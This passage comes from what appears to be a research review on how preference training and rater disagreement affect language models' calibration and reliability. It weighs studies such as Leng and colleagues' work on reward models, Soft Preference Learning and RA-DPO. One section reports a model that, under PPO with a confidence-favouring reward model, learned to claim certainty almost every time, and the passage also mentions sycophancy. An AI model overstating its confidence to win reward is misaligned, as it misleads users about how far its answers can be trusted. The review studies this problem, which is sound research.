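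The fine-tuning also seems to have barely changed the models' preferences. The share of UltraFeedback pairs in which a model gave the preferred answer the higher probability changed by less than two percentage points. Any collapse in ordinary conversation may therefore remain, even though the models' exam answers are better calibrated.

A second version also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for calibration error. It raised Tulu 3's accuracy to 83.4%, with a calibration error of 9.0%. When Xiao and colleagues removed the penalty, accuracy was higher, at 89.6%, and the error was 8.8%. The penalty clearly reduced the error in only one of the four models, Vicuna, where it also lowered accuracy by 23 points.

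### Splitting the β penalty

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, acts on the collapse more directly. The penalty for moving away from the starting model has two parts:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\,H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is large when the model gives answers that the starting model would find unlikely. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is large when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Ordinary training gives both parts the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, α, which changes the best model to

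$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, the starting model gives A and B equally often, and β = 0.1. Setting α = 0.1 gives ordinary RLHF, and the trained model gives A 98% of the time. With α = 0.2 the share falls to 88%, and with α = 1 it falls to 60%, which matches the raters.

They applied the method to a Mistral 7B SFT model and tested it on MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO made the model's calibration worse. Raising α reduced calibration error until it was lower than before DPO, while accuracy stayed about the same.

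On the easier problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, accuracy on the first attempt fell from 34.2% with DPO to 21.9% with α = 1.2β. But on the hardest problems, where the model had 128 attempts, the share solved rose from 48.8% with DPO to 58.3% with α = 1.1β, because more varied attempts were more likely to include a correct one.

This is good evidence that concentration contributes to overconfidence, since the preference data stayed the same and only the training objective changed. It provides little evidence about conflict between people, because the preferences came from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. The method also flattens the model's probabilities regardless of why they were concentrated. In theory, it produces the ordinary DPO model with every answer's probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled.

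### A reward for sounding sure

Leng and colleagues trace overconfidence in what models write to the reward model. They made two copies of each answer from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored the high-confidence copy higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. Even among answers that had lost their original comparison, the high-confidence copy won by 2,598 to 374.

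The effect was strong enough to outweigh differences in quality. ArmoRM scored the better answer higher in 92% of pairs without the ratings, but in only 41% when the worse answer had a high rating and the better answer had a low one.

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training in which a chosen answer should score higher with a high rating than with a low one, and a rejected answer should do the opposite. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts its score during PPO:

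$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, Δ is a running average of these scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 points if the stated confidence is 90% and loses 0.8 if it is 10%. For an answer one point below average, the gain and loss are reversed.

Averaged over the same 12 tests, the results were:

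| Training | Llama 3 8B: error | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | Mistral 7B: error | Mistral 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 35.5% | 59.2% | 36.9% | 59.5% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 40.3% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 59.6% |
| PPO-M | 31.5% | 60.2% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| PPO-C | 27.1% | 59.7% | 32.4% | 59.7% |

The second row shows why ordinary PPO did so little harm. Its training prompts didn't ask for a confidence rating, so responses seldom included one for the reward model to reward. When Leng and colleagues added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, the Llama model learned to claim certainty almost every time. On GSM8K problems answered without written reasoning, its accuracy was 10.5% and its calibration error was 89.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would for a model that always claimed to be certain.

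PPO-M used the same prompts as that version and changed only the reward model. The error fell by 8.8 points for Llama and 7.4 for Mistral, with no loss of accuracy. This is the cleanest experiment on a cause of overconfidence, and it didn't change the raters or remove their disagreements.

Leng and colleagues didn't show where the reward model's bias toward confidence came from. A bias shared by raters is a plausible source, since raters for Anthropic HH marked down answers that expressed uncertainty. But preference data rarely contain numerical confidence ratings, so the reward model must have generalized to them from some broader pattern. Leng and colleagues also didn't ask people to compare the confident and doubtful copies, and most of the error remained after both repairs.

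### A loss that only compares

Parikh and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the DPO loss, which depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers. The absolute probabilities can drift while the loss improves, as in likelihood displacement. They argue that this drift breaks the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

The argument shows that DPO doesn't protect calibration, but it doesn't explain why models should drift towards overconfidence. It also applies less well to a question with two possible labels. If the model gives nearly all its probability to those two, their ratio determines both probabilities, so they can't drift much.

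DPO can even improve calibration if the preference pairs favor well-calibrated confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) improved calibration by using DPO on pairs in which the chosen version stated lower confidence in false claims and higher confidence in true ones. Leng and colleagues found that further DPO on a new set of chosen and rejected answers cut Mistral's average error from 36.2% to 28.3%. Adding comparisons between high and low confidence ratings reduced it to 22.4%.

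The repair in *CATTO* adds a second loss that takes account of absolute probabilities. For each token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step, it is

$$z\,(1-c) + (1-z)\,c$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence in its preferred token and $z$ is an estimate of the chance that this token is right. The estimate comes from the gap between the probability of the correct token and that of its closest rival.

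Compared with DPO alone, the added loss lowered calibration error by 2.2 to 7.6 points when the model was trained and tested on the same dataset. Accuracy changed by −1.3 to +3.2 points. For models trained on MMLU and tested on other datasets, calibration error fell by 1.5 to 10.4 points.

However, the formula favours certainty over calibrated confidence. If the model is right 70% of the time, a confidence of 70% gives a loss of 0.42, while a confidence of 100% gives only 0.30. A squared penalty would be lowest at 70%. The benefit may instead come from the rejected answers, for which Parikh and colleagues reverse the target and so discourage confidence. The repair brought the error below the SFT model's on all five datasets, whereas DPO had barely changed the average, so the repair must have corrected overconfidence that was there before DPO.

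### Overconfidence without human preferences

Preference collapse can also explain why DPO damaged calibration in *Know When You're Wrong*, where the pairs came from correct answers rather than people's preferences. Suppose the model can't tell a set of yes-or-no questions apart, and "yes" is correct for 70% of them. SFT has its lowest loss when the model assigns "yes" a probability of 70%. In DPO's training pairs, "yes" wins 70% of the comparisons, just as if 70% of raters had preferred it. At β = 0.05, the value used in the experiment, DPO's ideal solution multiplies the starting odds of "yes" by $(0.7/0.3)^{20}$, or about 23 million.

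A real training run stops long before that point but moves in the same direction. The formula amplifies uncertainty about facts just as it amplifies a division of opinion.

Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check doesn't need preference pairs. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence on a competition test rose from about 88% to above 98%, and it stayed confident when it was wrong.

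*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) attributes this kind of damage to a reward that depends only on correctness. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. The proposed repair has the model state a confidence $q$ and subtracts a squared penalty, known as the Brier score, from the reward. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is

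$$0.6 - \big[0.6\,(1-q)^2 + 0.4\,q^2\big]$$

Claiming certainty receives an average reward of 0.20, while claiming 60% confidence receives 0.36, the highest possible average. Training with this reward improved calibration, but ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

Such training doesn't always create overconfidence, though. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* that three Qwen3 models were extremely overconfident before the training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GRPO raised the smallest model's accuracy from 67.5% to 73.7% and lowered its calibration error from 29.9% to 24.4%. Most of the drop in error came from the higher accuracy, because the model's confidence stayed close to 100%. SFT on the correct answers cut the error to 7.4%, with 68.6% accuracy.

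Models that reason before answering a multiple-choice question are overconfident partly because they mostly copy the conclusion of their reasoning when they write the final letter. The letter's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, not how likely that option is to be right. When Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option, the model switched to that option in at least 92% of cases, still with near-total confidence.

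Their repair trains the final letter separately and, after a wrong answer, pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all the options. The smallest model's error on CommonsenseQA fell from 24.4% to 16.0% with no loss of accuracy. The largest model's error fell from 14.8% to 10.6%, but its accuracy dropped from 83.8% to 82.4%.

Even the chat format may contribute to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer attributed to a user.

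### What disagreement still has to explain

Fixing overconfidence doesn't identify its cause. For example, temperature scaling removed 42% to 60% of the error in Xiao and colleagues' four models by dividing their scores by a number, but the lack of that division didn't cause the error. Experiments that produce overconfidence under known conditions are more informative. Overconfidence has appeared when a reward model gave higher scores to confident ratings, when correct answers were paired against wrong ones, and when a program assigned the rewards, and none of these conditions requires people to have different preferences.

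Preference collapse is the explanation closest to the hypothesis, but it doesn't support conflict between raters as the cause of overconfidence, since a divided vote moves the model less than a clear majority does. Conflict could still contribute indirectly if raters' other preferences cancel out and leave a shared liking for a confident tone. The shared liking would then push the model towards overconfidence, and disagreement would only make that liking easier to learn.

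So all of the measured loss of calibration can be explained without disagreement between people. Disagreement could still contribute, because none of these experiments varied how much the raters disagreed.

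## Experiments that vary raters and their disagreement

According to the hypothesis, disagreement between raters damages models. Other researchers treat disagreement as information and think that models get worse when developers discard it. Suppose six people judge whether a social media post is sexist and split three to three. A developer who keeps only one label per post has to break the tie, so the model learns that the post is clearly sexist or clearly not sexist, although the split suggests that the case is unclear.

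Training can use the split instead of hiding it. If a share $q$ of the raters say "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of $p$, the loss

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

is lowest at $p = q$, so an even split teaches the model to be unsure. With only a majority label of "yes", the loss keeps falling until $p$ reaches 1. In questions of safety, the minority may also have noticed a danger that the majority missed. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, suggest that the apparent noise in such ratings may be an essential safety signal.

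The hypothesis predicts that removing contested labels will make a model more reliable, while the opposing view predicts that it will make the model less reliable.

### Ratings from 1,095 people

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, and asked each to rate five chatbot answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality, on 1,761 different answers. All the prompts touched on gender. The answers varied widely because they came from an uncensored model that was sometimes instructed to reply as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

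People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but this includes cases where they differed only between "agree" and "strongly agree".

Some of the disagreement was related to raters' gender, politics and race. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than among white ones. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference on any of the five qualities, though raters in San Francisco and Tokyo may well differ more.

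People within each group also disagreed widely. For toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each gender, ethnic and political group that the researchers compared. A developer who recruited only liberals or only women would still have collected many conflicting labels.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven uncensored models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. In a check on 50 answers, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time. The researchers combined the results for the seven models into one average, giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

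To compare groups, they trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each:

| Models compared | Quality | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings, minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Trained on liberals' ratings, minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on white participants' ratings, minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

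All three differences are statistically significant but small, and changing whose ratings were used for one quality didn't significantly affect the other. For example, using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This may be because a rater who finds almost every answer emotionally aware gives the model little to learn from. If so, the groups may have used the scale differently while wanting much the same from a chatbot.

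This experiment shows that the choice of raters matters, but not whether conflict between groups of raters is harmful, because each model learned from a single group. Testing that would require another model trained on the same number of ratings, drawn from both men and women. If it were more toxic than both the men's model and the women's model, conflict between the groups would be the likely cause. Ali and colleagues had the data for this comparison but didn't make it.

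### Five ways to handle disagreement

Their next experiment comes closer to a direct test. They started with the same toxicity ratings each time and handled the disagreements in five ways before training. They don't list the size of each training set, but the number of labels follows from their rules:

| Labels kept | Approximate number | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
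| The average rating for each answer, rounded | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| The most common rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did and about six times as much as requiring full consensus. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information and that filtering it out weakens training.

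The full-consensus result is the least convincing. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring full consensus left about one label for every seven in the majority-vote set, or one for every 21 original ratings. Training on a random sample of 260 answers might have worked just as badly, but the researchers didn't test this. The remaining answers may also have been unbalanced. If raters agreed mainly about harmless answers, for instance, the model would have seen few clear examples of toxic ones.

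The small number of raters per answer explains the gap between averaging and majority voting better than dataset size does, since both methods keep one label per answer. With about three raters per answer and a five-point scale, all the raters could easily choose different points. If they choose 2, 4 and 5, no rating is the most common, so majority voting picks one at random and gives 2 a third of the time. The average is 3.7, which rounds to 4. Majority voting therefore often amounts to asking one person, which would explain why it did hardly better than using one rater.

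The averaging result is some evidence against the view that disagreement is information. The model trained on averaged ratings improved about as much as the model trained on every rating, even though averaging removes the disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a single 3, the same label as three ratings of 3. The benefit seems to come from using everyone's judgement, which cancels some individual error, and not from preserving the differences between people.

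The comparison is also some evidence against the hypothesis. If conflicting labels damaged the model, averaging them should have helped by removing the conflict while keeping most of the information. Instead, the model trained on every conflicting rating was slightly less toxic than the one trained on averages. However, it had three times as many labels, which could have hidden a small amount of damage from the conflict.

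Simplifying the rating scale had a smaller effect. Reducing the scale from five points to three lowered the improvement from 0.242 to 0.225, and reducing it to a yes-or-no label lowered the improvement to 0.198. The yes-or-no version left out all neutral ratings, so part of that loss may again come from having less data.

### Training on two criteria together

One of the results of Ali and colleagues does favour the hypothesis. They combined the preference pairs for toxicity with those for emotional awareness, and compared DPO with the reinforcement learning method GRPO:

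| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on toxicity | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO on emotional awareness | about −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO on both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO on both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

With DPO, adding emotional awareness as a second criterion cut the improvement in toxicity by about a third. The two criteria sometimes conflict. When participants rated an answer as emotionally aware, they also rated it as toxic 20.8% of the time. An answer can show an understanding of an angry user's feelings and still insult the people the user is angry with.

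However, training on emotional awareness alone also made the models less toxic, so the two criteria agreed more often than they clashed. The combined result lies between the two separate ones, as one would expect from a compromise. But in the experiment by Thakkar and colleagues, mixing helpfulness and harmlessness left one model more toxic than training on either alone. Both experiments show that mixing criteria can give a worse result than training on one of them alone. In the first experiment, the same people rated both toxicity and emotional awareness, so conflict between people can't explain the worse result.

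The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of raters. DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO and improved emotional awareness about three times as much. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because DPO learned from answers that people had rated, while GRPO needs scores for new answers that the model writes during training and that no participant had seen.

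### When evenly split labels do harm

*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) removed contested labels without also shrinking the dataset, though for a narrower task, deciding whether a social media post is sexist. It used EXIST 2023, a set of 6,920 posts in English and Spanish, each labeled by six people. In each preference pair, the majority's label was the chosen answer and the opposite label was the rejected one.

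They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall. For sexist posts, precision is the share of flagged posts that really are sexist, and recall is the share of sexist posts that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

They calculated F1 for non-sexist posts in the same way and averaged the two. These are the results for GPT-4o trained with DPO:

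| Training pairs | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| Only posts with a 3–3 split | 665 | 0.653 |
| Only unanimous posts | 554 | 0.800 |
| A random half of all posts | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| The half with the highest agreement | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| All posts | 5,536 | 0.821 |

Training GPT-4o only on evenly split posts made it worse than no training did, while training it on a smaller number of unanimous posts clearly improved it. This seems to be strong evidence that conflicting labels are harmful, but removing the contested posts from a larger set barely helped. The half with the highest agreement had no 3–3 or 4–2 splits, which made up 38% of a random half, yet its F1 was only 0.005 higher, well within what chance would produce.

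Both results can be true because the effect of a bad label depends on the other labels in the dataset. When raters split 3–3, there is no majority, so the recorded label is arbitrary. A model trained only on such posts has no consistent pattern to learn, only accidental regularities in the labels. In the full dataset, these posts make up 12% of the total. Suppose the labels on the other 88% are right and half of the arbitrary ones are right by luck. Then 94 out of every 100 pairs push the model in the right direction and 6 push it in the wrong one. Removing the contested pairs would leave 88 pushing in the right direction and none in the wrong one, so the overall direction would be nearly the same.

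The training records support this. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, the DPO loss for evenly split posts was 0.693, or log 2. A model has this loss when its implied scores for both answers are equal, so the model had learned almost nothing from these posts. The loss was lower on every other selection of posts.

Wang and colleagues also removed the evenly split (3–3) posts while keeping the number of pairs at 554, using Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. F1 was 0.529 and 0.533 without those posts, against 0.533 and 0.543 for random selections that included them. Training only on evenly split posts had lowered F1 below its starting value in GPT-4o but not in these two models.

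However, the small models are a weak test. Wang and colleagues could raise these models' F1 above the result of DPO on the full dataset without any training, just by changing how probable "yes" had to be before the model answered "yes". Much of the effect of training on these models was apparently to shift that threshold.

Two further experiments bear on the rival explanations. In one, the researchers replaced the majority label on each post with the vote of one randomly chosen rater, which flipped 17% of the labels in the random selection. F1 fell by only 1.7 points on Llama and 0.4 on Qwen, as expected if scattered errors largely cancel out. In the other, they compared 554 randomly chosen unanimous posts with 554 posts drawn from the whole dataset. Llama scored lower with the unanimous posts (an F1 of 0.512 against 0.543), while Qwen scored almost the same with either set. Filtering for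 consensus can therefore lower F1 even when the number of posts is the same, perhaps because it leaves out the harder kinds of post. The drop is modest, which makes it more likely that lack of data caused most of the poor result for full consensus in the experiment by Ali and colleagues.

A contested pair may also harm one kind of training but help another. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings and used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The closer the ratings, the lower the trained model's win rate. But the close pairs improved results when the researchers first trained with DPO on the easier pairs, then used SFT to imitate the chosen answers from the close ones. Knowing which of two almost equally good answers won is of little use, but both may be worth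 imitating. The ratings came from language models, so this experiment concerns close comparisons in general rather than disagreements between people.

### Disagreement as a reason not to answer

Wang and colleagues found disagreement more useful after training, for choosing which posts a model should answer. They gave every test post a score that combined the raters' agreement, the model's confidence and a measure of uncertainty about individual words. Their version of GPT-4o, trained on data that included each high-agreement pair twice, was right on 82.8% of all posts. Its accuracy rose to 96.2% when it answered only the half with the highest scores, compared with 87.9% when the half was chosen by the model's confidence alone.

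This supports the view that disagreement is information, since doubtful cases could be identified from the raters' votes but not from the model's confidence. But part of the gain comes from how the test defines a correct answer, which on EXIST is the majority vote. When raters split 3–3 on a post, even a perfect model could only guess which label the dataset records as correct.

For DPO, choosing by the model's own confidence worked better than choosing by the combined score on a second dataset, EDOS, where experts settled the correct labels, although the models were also smaller. In deployment, new posts would also not come with labels from six raters. When Wang and colleagues instead predicted the raters' agreement from the text, accuracy on the chosen half of the EXIST posts fell to 88.7%.

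### A separate reward model for each person

If models become unreliable because they are trained on conflicting choices, giving each person a separate reward model should prevent the damage. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on three datasets. They started with a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on one user's choices at a time, and checked for side effects with the RewardBench test set.

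| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | How often each user sided with the majority | Safety and reasoning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated people | 100% | 51–59% | Substantially worse |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models acting as users | 87% | 33–93% | Substantially worse |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real raters of summaries | 49% | 81–87% | Almost unchanged |

The largest decline was about 20%. Each reward model learned from a single simulated user whose choices were perfectly consistent, so conflict within the training data can't have caused this decline.

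More likely, the models lost some of what they had learned about safety while training on preferences that had little to do with it. If a user always prefers short, informal answers, those choices don't train a reward model to keep penalising dangerous ones. Dong and colleagues compared the results with the reward model before this extra training, so their comparison can't show whether training on everyone's pooled choices would have done more or less harm.

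Personalisation helped predict what people wanted. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A shared reward model predicted this user's choices poorly, while a separate one predicted them well. When users strongly disagreed, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. On the Reddit summaries, most methods performed about equally well because the five real raters mostly agreed. The evidence supports the complaint that shared models serve minorities badly, but not the idea that separate models are safer.

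### Diverse raters who choose between similar answers

Datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment seem well suited to testing the hypothesis because they record who made each choice. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used DPO to train Llama models on PRISM. They trained one version on 57,750 pairs from all 1,394 raters, and another on 5,737 pairs from a panel of 145 raters chosen by lottery to match the American population in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status.

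The researchers judged the models against 75 rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on these rules and ranked the models' answers. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on data from the panel beat the one trained on data from everybody 61.8% of the time.

A tenth of the raters produced a better model, which might suggest that a less varied crowd is safer. But the quotas were there to keep the panel varied, and only 56 of its members lived in the United States. Sana and colleagues credit the panel's representativeness. Their own mathematics gives a reason to doubt this. Let $L_i$ be the average loss on rater $i$'s pairs, $c_i$ the chance that the lottery selects this rater, and $k$ the size of the panel $S$. Averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw, the training loss is

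$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S} L_i\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} c_i L_i$$

The right-hand side describes a third version of the model, which was trained on all the raters but gave each a weight of $c_i$. This weighting targets the same representative mix that the panel has on average, yet the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. Most of the panel's advantage must have come from something else, such as the particular people the lottery drew or the extra repetition. Every version was trained for the same number of steps, so training used each of the panel's pairs about 20 times instead of twice. Stopping earlier, so that the models' parameters had changed by similar amounts, reduced the advantage only slightly. A panel of 145 raters chosen purely at random would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison didn't include one.

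PRISM may also contain less conflict over values than the diversity of its raters suggests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values they wanted chatbot answers to express. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. When a model gave four answers to a prompt, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Someone who wants a religious reply to a message about grief can't express that preference if all the answers are secular.

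Training experiments in the same study confirmed the problem. SFT, DPO and GRPO were all poor at steering a model towards particular values when it was trained on PRISM's answers. They worked much better after the researchers asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. A test of the hypothesis therefore needs answers that differ on the points people disagree about. If a model trained on PRISM showed no loss of reliability, that might be because PRISM's answers gave raters little to disagree about.

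*MixDPO* keeps contested pairs but lets the strength of a preference vary. Ordinary DPO uses one fixed number for β, while MixDPO draws it from a distribution learned during training. MixDPO outperformed ordinary DPO overall, by 11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B, and the gains were largest where preferences seemed most varied. This suggests ordinary DPO handles varied preferences less well than it could, but the study measured only win rates and how strongly the models favoured the chosen answers.

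HelpSteer3 is a newer dataset with three to five raters per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) explains that its developers left pairs with large disagreements out of reward model training because the task might be too subjective or some raters might have missed something important. The first reason concerns differences in taste and the second concerns labelling error, but the filter doesn't distinguish between them. The developers released the excluded pairs, so other researchers could directly compare a model trained with them to one trained without them.

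### What nobody measured

Several of these studies changed either the raters or the amount of disagreement, but they measured only a few dimensions of reliability:

| Study | What differed between training runs | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Groups of raters, handling of disagreement, number of criteria | Toxicity and emotional awareness |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of contested labels | Detection of sexist posts |
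| Pang and colleagues | Closeness of the two answers' ratings | Win rates |
| Dong and colleagues | Personalised training of reward models | Prediction of preferences, safety and reasoning |
| Sana and colleagues | Choice and weighting of raters | Agreement with publicly chosen rules |

None of these experiments tested whether more disagreement makes a model less truthful. The closest evidence comes from Ali and colleagues, who used 1,000 MMLU questions to check general knowledge. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy rose by 0.1 points after training on every rating and fell by 1.1 after training on full consensus. Qwen3-14B accounted for almost all of this gap. Across the other six models, each of the five ways of handling disagreement lowered average accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points. These results show no sign that conflicting ratings damage knowledge, but two of the seven models scored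 no better than guessing, and a model can still give a false answer to a question it could answer correctly.

Calibration is almost as neglected. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's average confidence exceeded its F1 by 0.24 before training and by 0.10 after their version of DPO. They don't report this gap for the model trained only on posts that split raters evenly, the one that could show whether disagreement makes a model overconfident.

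None of these studies measured sycophancy or privacy either. Ali and colleagues collected ratings of stereotypical bias but didn't train models on those ratings or test their trained models for stereotypical bias. Sycophancy would be particularly hard to study with PRISM or Community Alignment. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that in both datasets, the person who wrote the prompt also chose between the answers. Shapira and colleagues expect this to make models more sycophantic, so its effect could be mistaken for an effect of disagreement.
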